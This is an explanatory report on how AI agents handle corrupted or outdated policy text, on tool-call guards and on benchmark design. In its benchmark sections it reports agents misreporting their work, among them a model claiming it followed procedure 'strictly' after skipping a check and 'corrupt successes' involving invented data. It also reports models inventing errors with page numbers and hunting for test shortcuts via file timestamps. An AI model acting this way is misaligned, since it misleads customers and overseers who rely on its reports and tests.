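The best evidence for this approach comes from company accounts. US companies tag each figure in their annual reports with what it measures, using a format called XBRL. In a study of 5,000 annual reports, researchers asked a language model for 26 accounting figures and supplied the reports in three formats. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo) gives the overall error rates. Markelevich (2025), one of the researchers, gives the rates for scale errors, in which a number is wrong by a factor such as a thousand. The last column is the difference between the two rates.

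| Format | All errors | Scale errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 8.16% | 10.08% |
| HTML, the format of web pages | 15.75% | 5.81% | 9.94% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 0.11% | 9.08% |

XBRL almost eliminated scale errors but did little to reduce other errors, such as taking a figure from the wrong line. In plain text, the model had to connect a number with a note elsewhere reading "in thousands", whereas XBRL gives the full amount in dollars.

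The result only partly applies to policies. A structured record should stop an approval limit from gaining an extra zero before it reaches the agent, but the agent may still apply the wrong rule. The study also compared digital formats with one another, so it doesn't measure how many scanning errors a company would avoid.

A clerk who types structured records from the signed policy can also enter 5,000 by mistake. It's safer for the managers to approve the record itself as the authoritative text and to generate the readable handbook from it.

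### Start and end dates

With dates in separate fields, a program can select the right version before any search for similar wording begins. A version applies at time *t* if

start ≤ *t* < end

For the headphones bought in summer, this removes the 60-day rule from the search. The shop still has to decide which date to use for *t*. If customers who bought in May keep the old terms, *t* must be the purchase date, not the date of the request.

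Software can also check that each version ends exactly when the next one starts. If the managers publish the 30-day rule but forget to end the old one, both would be in force from 1 June, so the software can reject the update until somebody fixes it.

Sulpovar and colleagues tested selection by approved version on 30 questions designed to attract outdated documents. It produced acceptable answers to 97% of them, against 90% to 93% for keyword search, a gap of only one or two answers. It more clearly reduced the amount of text the model had to read, to about a third as much.

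The re-ranking experiment by Ahmed and colleagues showed that dates protect the shop only if they are correct. Even correct dates don't protect it from a misread digit in the current version.

### Restoring rules after compaction

Chen proposes storing rules outside the agent's history and inserting them again, word for word, after every compaction. In tests on the same seven models, this reduced violations from 30% to zero and added only about 47 tokens to the context. The method protects the shop's approval sentence from a careless summary. But if the stored text wrongly has a $5,000 limit, the agent will receive that limit again after every compaction.

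Somebody also has to choose which rules to restore. Restoring one sentence takes almost no space, but restoring a 124-page handbook would use up much of what compaction had just freed.

Existing products restore only some material after compaction. According to Anthropic, Claude Code re-reads up to five files, choosing the most recently modified. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only a reference to the file's location. It could therefore leave out a policy if the agent had changed five other files more recently, and it would not restore the text of a long handbook.

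### Test questions with known answers

The shop can also test the whole path at once by giving the agent made-up requests and comparing its actions with answers a person worked out from the signed policy.

| Invented request | Correct action | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $501, day 10, no approval | Ask a manager | "not" lost, $5,000 limit, approval sentence missing |
| $500, day 10, no approval | Pay | Approval limit too low |
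| $80, day 31 | Refuse | 80-day or 60-day refund period |
| $80, day 30 | Pay | Refund period too short |
| $80, day 10, opened box | Pay | Deleted sentence restored |

The test amounts are right next to the limits because a test reveals a changed limit only if its amount falls between the old limit and the new one. If the original limit is $500, a $900 request would reveal a change to $5,000 but not a change to $800, while a $501 request would reveal both.

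Each test needs several runs, because an agent can do the right thing by chance. When Chen's models had no rule, they took the forbidden action in only 47% of runs. If the approval sentence were missing, an agent that behaved like them would pass a single run 53% of the time, but would pass all five of five independent runs only about 4% of the time.

The shop should repeat the tests after every change to the policy, parser, search index or model. It should also run some of them late in a long session, because a freshly started agent has not yet lost anything to compaction.

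Tests cover only the rules that somebody thought to ask about. Few people would think to test for a rule that the managers deleted last year, so it makes sense to add a test question whenever they delete one. If a model writes the expected answers from the parsed copy, the tests will count the copy's errors as correct.

### Guards on tool calls

A *deterministic guard* is an ordinary program that checks each tool call before it runs. It receives the tool's name, the details of the call and the relevant records, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It contains no language model, so the same call with the same records always gets the same result. By contrast, Anthropic describes rules files in Claude Code as "context, not enforced configuration". Developers who want to block an action whatever the model decides have to attach a program that runs before the tool.

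In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four guards for a simulated airline whose tools would carry out even forbidden requests. One blocks the cancellation of bookings that don't qualify, and another blocks changes to the number of passengers.

| Model and test | Success without guards | Success with guards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 5 runs of each of 50 tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
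| GPT-4o-mini, repeated with 15 new runs of each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs of each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The guards improved success as well as compliance because a rejection gave the agent a chance to try something else. Without guards, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left wrong records and no error message. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain because the researchers did not repeat it, and the margin of error allows for a gain anywhere from almost zero to about 21 points.

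The guards varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation guard rejected 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage guard rejected 42, only two of them correctly. Reddy and colleagues had written both by hand from an intact policy, so even a guard based on a correct policy needs checking. Guards also suit only rules that a program can decide from the records, such as whether an approval code is present, and not those that require judgment, such as whether a customer's circumstances are exceptional.

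The obvious guard for the shop is a check in the payment tool that rejects any refund over $500 without an approval code. It would stop the $900 camera refund whether the agent's copy had lost the word "not", gained a zero or lost the whole sentence.

### Guards built from a corrupted copy

Writing guards by hand takes time, so a company may prefer to have a model derive them from the policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that does this. Its guards reduced the share of record-changing actions that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on simulated airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a simulated shop.

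A guard enforces a faulty rule "exactly as written", as Yu and colleagues put it. One policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the system turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by running the guard on records of tasks that an agent had completed successfully without it. The guard would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests.

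Replaying old records works well for catching guards that are too strict, but a guard with a $5,000 limit would pass because it refuses fewer refunds than the correct one. Yu and colleagues also check each rule for structural faults, such as blocking a tool the agent needs to comply, but the $5,000 rule has no such fault. If the shop compiled its guard from the same text that its agent reads, both would use the $5,000 limit, and the $900 refund would go out.

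The shop can avoid this by having someone build a guard from the signed policy without looking at the parsed text. The mismatch between this guard and the agent's copy is defined like the copy gap, with the guard in place of the authoritative text. For refunds without approval, the agent's copy allows up to $5,000 and the guard allows up to $500, so the mismatch contains every amount above $500, up to and including $5,000. To find the mismatch before a customer does, the shop can compile the agent's copy into a second guard and run both guards on a range of amounts and dates. If their results differ, someone has to find out which one is wrong.

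In daily use, a separate guard exposes only copies that are too lenient, because it acts only when the agent attempts something forbidden. An agent whose copy wrongly bans refunds on opened items never tries to issue one, so the guard has nothing to reject. Running the two guards side by side would also reveal that error.

Yu and colleagues' evaluation shows the benefit of a second set of rules. They measured their compiled guard for the simulated shop against rules they had written by hand. Of the 40 violations the guard let through, 21 involved two clauses it lacked, one of which restricts where a refund may be sent. The handwritten rules had also covered these clauses poorly at first, which the researchers discovered only when they had another model review a sample of calls and checked its objections against the records. Correcting the handwritten rules raised the measured violation rate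 from 3.3% to 6.9%. Two sets of rules can thus share a gap even when people prepare them separately.

### Which check catches which error

The table assumes that the scanner or parser caused the misreadings and restored the deleted sentence, that the search returned the older version, and that compaction removed the approval sentence. "Yes" means the check catches or prevents the error if people apply it properly. "Maybe" means the result depends on whether two parsers make the same mistake, whether the tests cover the right situation, or whether the shop compares its guards side by side. Under these assumptions, a hash catches none of the six errors, because nobody altered a stored file after hashing it.

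| Check | "not" lost | $500 read as $5,000 | 30 read as 80 | Older version retrieved | Approval sentence missing | Struck-out sentence restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the parsed text | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Two extractions compared | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No | No | Maybe |
| Human review against the page image | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Structured text instead of a scan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
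| Start and end dates | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rules restored after compaction | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Test questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Guard compiled from the agent's copy | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Guard built separately from the signed policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe |

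## Measuring how agents behave under corrupted rules

Researchers usually test agents on written policies by giving the agent a text, treating that text as correct, and grading the agent's actions against it. An agent whose corrupted copy of the shop's policy had a $5,000 limit could therefore pay the $900 camera refund without approval and get full marks.

### What existing benchmarks reward

HANDBOOK.md, the test by Panavas and colleagues, puts an agent to work in one of ten invented companies, with files, email, chat and often a calendar. In one of its 65 tasks, the agent schedules exit interviews according to a 41-page staff manual and its author's emailed amendments. Programs check the final state of the files and accounts. Across all tasks they apply 824 criteria, 592 for things the agent should have done and 232 for things it should have left alone. In the interview task, the calendar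 must end up with exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus three new interviews.

An agent passes a trial only if it meets every criterion. Allowing one miss would raise the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 21.9% to about 46%, because many failed trials miss only one criterion. But that criterion is often an important check. Under one handbook, lab results must be from the last six months, and the results in the patient's folder were a day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the results, then reported that it had followed the procedure "strictly".

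The task writers for HANDBOOK.md changed the rules in each handbook so that models couldn't rely on memory. For example, they changed who may approve a dismissal, or whether a lab result stays valid for six months or twelve. They wrote the criteria from the changed text. A faulty conversion could produce exactly the same page. HANDBOOK.md is right to reward obedience to the changed rules, because they are the authoritative text in its invented company. For the same reason, its scores can't show what an agent would do with a corrupted rule.

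The test also gives the agent little room to flag a strange rule. Its instructions tell it not to ask the user for more information, and the exact counts penalise extra messages. An agent that emailed the manual's author to question a rule would fail the interview task, because the mailbox must contain only its original seven emails.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examine how agents reach the right result. They ran three models on τ-bench, the customer service test that Choi and colleagues adapted, and had GPT-5 judge each conversation. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it ends with the right records but the agent broke a rule, misstated the policy, made up data, claimed something it hadn't done, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. The term describes the agent's conduct, not corrupted copies of its rules. Between 27% and 78% of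 successes were corrupt in this sense.

| Model | Shop: all successes | Shop: proper successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: proper successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as other models', which may have helped it. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them, but this doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

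Their measure of policy compliance depends on the policy in the agent's context, which is the operative copy *C*:

policy compliance = 1 if every action satisfies *C*, otherwise 0

An agent given the copy that has lost the word "not" would score 1 for paying the $900 at once and 0 for seeking a manager's approval. A related measure checks what the agent tells customers about the policy. If the copy had a $5,000 limit and the agent correctly told a customer that the limit was $500, the measure would count this as inventing a rule.

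*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's own rules. The model that grades the answers to its 596 prompts reads the Model Spec as written. These tests need a fixed text because they measure obedience to it. τ-bench and HANDBOOK.md also keep their answer keys separate from the text the agent reads. A researcher could therefore corrupt that text, leave the key alone, and see which agents still do what the original policy requires.

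### Whether the rule reached the agent

An agent that does the wrong thing may never have received the right rule, or may have received it and ignored it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) measures these two failures separately. In its scenario, a business customer wants a refund after an outage. Under the policy, the agent must open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension, and then offer a 50% credit. It may refund up to $500 only if the customer declines both offers.

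Six models each ran the scenario five times under each of three arrangements and fetched the policy in all 90 runs. In the part where the customer declines the extension and asks for a refund, agents with direct access to every tool did everything correctly in 20 of 30 runs. Agents that handed work to specialists did so in 9, and agents using Skilder, the company's own product, in 19. Since every agent fetched the policy, the failures must have come after that step.

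When the conversation continued until a refund was allowed, agents under the three arrangements paid too early in 9, 18 and 5 of 30 runs. A guard that checked the order of the steps reduced early payments to zero in both arrangements where the researchers tried it. All four authors work for the company, so they have an interest in the results, but the direct-access agents did about as well as Skilder, and the guard worked without Skilder.

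A test of corrupted rules needs to separate agents that resist a corrupted clause from those that do the right thing only because they never read it. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tested mathematical agents by giving them wrong results from their tools. In 27 of the 248 trials planned for corruption, the agent never called the tool in question, so the analysis leaves those trials out. Counting them would have made the agents look more resistant than they were. In tests of corrupted policies, a log of the text that reached the model is enough to find such cases.

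### The nearest existing tests

As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to change a policy's wording without telling the agent, score the agent against the original wording, and count how often it reports the error. Several tests do part of this. Chen's compaction experiments count violations after a rule has disappeared, but not how often agents report that it is missing. Choi and colleagues use policies that were drafted with gaps, so there is no correct original for an agent to ask about.

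Part of *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how agents behave under corrupted rules. Seven models each built a customer support agent from each of five versions of a company's documents, and the researchers tested every agent on the same 67 support tickets. One version stated all the rules clearly. Another split rules across pages, a third omitted decisive clauses from two rules, a fourth added old drafts that contradicted current rules, and a fifth buried the rules among unrelated files.

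Deleting clauses lowered success the most, by a median of 15 percentage points. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exports of audit logs. An agent that noticed the gap should have left the team blank or passed the ticket to a person. The agents built by six of the seven models failed every ticket about these exports. They sent the request to a team that appeared only in a retired note, and told the customer that it had gone there.

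The contradictory drafts did no harm, but each had a date or a label marking it as a draft or an archived page. The shop's old 60-day page might have no date or label. The benchmark also has no version with a wrong number or a missing "not", and it doesn't report how often agents flagged a problem.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, offer a better model for outdated rules, although they test models that check answers rather than agents that act. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards called RFCs and keeps an index of which RFC replaced which. From 48 replacements, the researchers generated four kinds of answer:

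- One cites the old RFC after its replacement, which is wrong.
- One cites the new RFC.
- One cites the old RFC for a date when it was still in force.
- One cites a different old RFC, which a later one amended but did not replace.

A model that objects to anything old would catch every wrong answer, but it would also reject correct answers with earlier dates. One open model in a pilot study did almost this. The researchers also count a catch only if the model names the outdated document and objects because a newer one replaced it.

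Each model read summaries of both documents, with any mention of the replacement removed. In some runs, it also received a line from a register that had lost half its entries and therefore listed some replaced documents as "in force".

| Model | Outdated citations caught from the summaries alone | Caught when the register wrongly listed them as in force |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
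| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When warned that the register was incomplete, every model except Gemma recovered most of the catches it had lost, but false alarms also returned. One status line can therefore change the result almost completely, so anyone who publishes a flag rate should also publish everything the agent could read. For the shop, an incomplete register of current policies could make an agent less likely to notice an old rule.

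### A paired test, step by step

A test of corrupted rules can compare the same agent on the same requests with a clean copy and a corrupted one.

1. **Check the policy.** People who know the rules confirm the clean text and work out the right action for each request from it.
2. **Make one change.** The tester alters a single clause in a way that a parser, search system or summariser might. With two changes in one copy, it would be hard to tell which one caused a failure.
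3. **Choose requests that the change affects.** These are the situations in the copy gap, such as the $900 camera refund if $500 has become $5,000.
4. **Run the agent on both copies.** Each run starts afresh, and everything except the changed clause stays the same. The agent always has a way to message the person responsible for the policy, or it couldn't flag anything.
5. **Score both runs against the clean policy.** A program can check the payments, and a person or a second model reads the agent's messages for flags.

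The test also needs copies that the agent should not flag. Some contain harmless changes, such as "$500.00" for "$500", and these could come from the variations that Doulcet and colleagues list. Others contain rules that are odd but genuine, such as the 80-day refund period that the second shop's managers chose.

The second shop's page looks exactly like the first shop's corrupted one, so the tester should put evidence of the difference somewhere else. The customer's receipt shows a refund period of 30 days in the corrupted case and 80 in the genuine one. An agent that checks the receipt can flag the corrupted page and accept the genuine one. Devanathan and colleagues use a similar method in their support tickets, many of which come in pairs with the same opening message but different details and different right answers. An agent that always guesses the same way gets at least one ticket in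 each pair wrong.

Some corrupted copies should come with no such evidence, because corrupted copies in real use often have none. Results for these copies belong in a separate column. The results show how much harm would get through, but an agent can't flag more of these copies without also flagging more of their genuine counterparts.

### Five measures

Let *K* be the number of runs on a corrupted copy in which the clause, or the passage it was missing from, reached the agent, counting only tasks that the agent gets right with the clean copy. If an agent pays large refunds without approval even when its copy is correct, doing the same with a corrupted copy is not evidence that the corruption affected it. Ahmed and colleagues restricted their count of flipped answers for a similar reason. The results in the table are invented.

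| Measure | Formula | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-compliance rate | Runs that carry out the corrupted rule without flagging it ÷ *K* | 40 ÷ 160 = 25% |
| Flag rate | Runs that flag the corrupted rule ÷ *K* | 96 ÷ 160 = 60% |
| Silent-repair rate | Runs that follow the original rule instead of the copy, without a flag ÷ *K* | 16 ÷ 160 = 10% |
| Correct location | Runs that flag the corrupted rule ÷ runs that flag anything | 96 ÷ 120 = 80% |
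| False-alarm rate | Sound clauses flagged ÷ sound clauses read, in clean and control runs | 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5% |

The remaining 8 of the 160 runs ended some other way, for example with a refusal and no explanation.

A flag should count only if it identifies the right clause and the right kind of problem. An agent that calls an 80-day period bad for business is criticizing the rule without reporting a copying error. If a sentence is missing, the agent has to say what seems to be absent or where the gap is. The tester should also record whether the agent raised the flag before or after acting, because reporting doubts after paying $900 doesn't prevent the payment.

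Silent repair is the hardest behavior to measure. If an agent whose corrupted rules set a $5,000 limit asks a manager about a $900 refund, it may have guessed the original limit, or it may ask about every large payment. Running the same request in a shop whose limit really is $5,000 helps distinguish these explanations. If the agent asks as often there, it is probably just cautious.

Counting only tasks that the agent gets right can also distort comparisons between agents. A weak agent may succeed only on easy tasks, so its rates would describe a different set of tasks from a strong agent's. Testers can also report the rates for only the tasks that every agent gets right. They should require success in most of several clean runs, since one success may be luck.

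### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose, again as an illustration, that 1% of the clauses agents read at work are corrupted, and that agents have the 60% flag rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the table. Among 10,000 clauses, 100 are corrupted and the agents flag 60 of them. They also flag 495 of the 9,900 sound clauses. The share of flags that are right is

60 ÷ (60 + 495) ≈ 11%

In general, if *q* is the share of clauses that are corrupted, *f* the flag rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

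share of flags that are right = *qf* ÷ (*qf* + (1 − *q*)*a*)

Catching more errors would barely help. Even if the agents flagged every corrupted clause, only about 17% of their flags would be right. If they kept catching corrupted clauses at the original rate, they would have to cut false alarms from 5% to about 0.6% for half of their flags to be right. The share of correct flags also depends on how common corruption is. If the company used the same agents on old scans in which 10% of clauses are corrupted, 57% of their flags would be right.

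Whether 11% is acceptable depends on the cost of checking. At $10 a flag, the managers would spend $5,550 to find 60 errors, or about $92 per error. That is cheap if an error leads to several unapproved $900 refunds, provided the managers keep reading the flags.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and real rates vary widely with the question. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tests how well models judge the quality of written requirements. The median false-alarm rate was 9% when models judged whether a requirement was complete, 17% when they judged whether it was necessary, and zero when they judged whether it was correct. At 9%, only about 6% of the flags in the example would be right.

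A benchmark that reports only how many errors agents catch can rank them badly. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) has coding agents write checks for whether a program meets its specification. GPT-5.6 Sol detected faulty programs on eight percentage points more tasks than GLM-5.3, but it also rejected correct programs on eight points more. The two agents got both kinds of program right on about the same share of tasks.

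### What could make the results misleading

The easiest mistake is to plant errors that are too obvious. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) inserted three kinds of error into academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. In the smaller batches, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain", but only 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 spelling mistakes. The samples are small, but the results match Luo and colleagues' evidence that models notice implausible claims more often. A test full of absurd refund limits would make agents look safer than they are. Publishing results separately for each kind of corruption avoids much of this problem.

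The prompt can also reveal that the rules may contain errors. An agent told to "check the policy for errors" is doing a different task from one told to "handle this refund", and it may report errors that aren't there. When Parekh and colleagues gave a model links to 48 papers in batches of eight, it found only 4 of 144 planted errors and invented others in the same style, including a "telepathic squirrel". The model may not have read all the papers, but it still gave page numbers and reasons for the errors it invented. A test of ordinary work should use ordinary instructions, with any hint about errors as a separate condition.

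Agents may also work out that they are in a test. Some of the models that built agents for Devanathan and colleagues searched for shortcuts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon examined file timestamps to the nanosecond to find pages that a script had edited, and a DeepSeek model referred to a "hidden test" 86 times. In a corruption test, a recent timestamp could reveal which file contains the planted error. Testers can remove that clue by writing every file afresh, including the clean copies. A model may still suspect a test for other reasons and read the policy more carefully than it would in real use. Testers can search the agent's reasoning for such suspicions, though a model may not write them down.

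Answer keys contain errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits nine public benchmarks in which models apply written policies to cases, and describes an official answer that contradicts both the policy and the facts of the case. In a corruption test, an error like this could cause a correct flag to be scored as a false alarm. The "clean" policy may also contain real errors. Parekh and colleagues cite earlier work in which human reviewers found that most of the errors that models reported but nobody had planted were genuine. Evaluators should therefore check apparent false alarms against the source before counting them.

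Devanathan and colleagues took several precautions that would suit this test. They wrote a simple program that follows the rules exactly and confirmed that it passed every ticket. People who had not seen the answers checked that each ticket had only one correct answer. The researchers then altered the expected results one at a time to check that the scoring program rejected each wrong version. Guo and Wolfe tested their grading instructions in a similar way, on sample answers that people had already marked as compliant or not. The same method could check whether a model reading the agent's messages recognises a flag.

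Any of these rates is unreliable if it is measured on too few tasks. A corrupted-compliance rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 160 independent runs and about 15 with 30 runs. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes even more data. An agent that flags none of 100 sound clauses could still have a true rate of 3%, and at that rate five in six flags in the earlier example would be wrong. Repeating one corruption many times doesn't solve this. "Dolphin choir" made up 37 of the 60 absurd phrases that Parekh and colleagues scored, so the results depended heavily on one phrase. A test needs many different policies, corruptions and customers.

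### Where test cases could come from

Parser errors are the most direct source of test cases. A tester can introduce errors from Doulcet and colleagues' list into a policy one at a time, and the list's severity levels help in choosing errors that would change a decision. The real mistakes in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* include a wrong paragraph number in a legal text. An agent that follows a reference to the wrong paragraph may apply the wrong rule, even though both rules are intact. To learn which errors are common in its own policies, a company can run its scans through its parser, have people mark the errors, and use the marked errors as test cases.

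Testers can get outdated rules from version histories with little extra work, because the publisher has already recorded which text replaced which and when. Shah and colleagues took their correct answers from the RFC index, without any human labelling. Amended laws and old company handbooks would also work. The tester gives the agent last year's page and scores its behaviour against this year's. As a control, the tester gives the agent the same page with a request that the old rule still governs, such as a refund for something bought before the change.

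HANDBOOK.md could become such a test with modest changes. A tester could restore one rule in a handbook to its wording in the base handbook and keep the criteria that go with the newer wording. The criteria would also have to permit messages that flag a suspected error. The tasks may be too hard as they stand, since even the best model failed most trials. Scoring only the criteria that depend on the changed rule would make more of the tasks usable.
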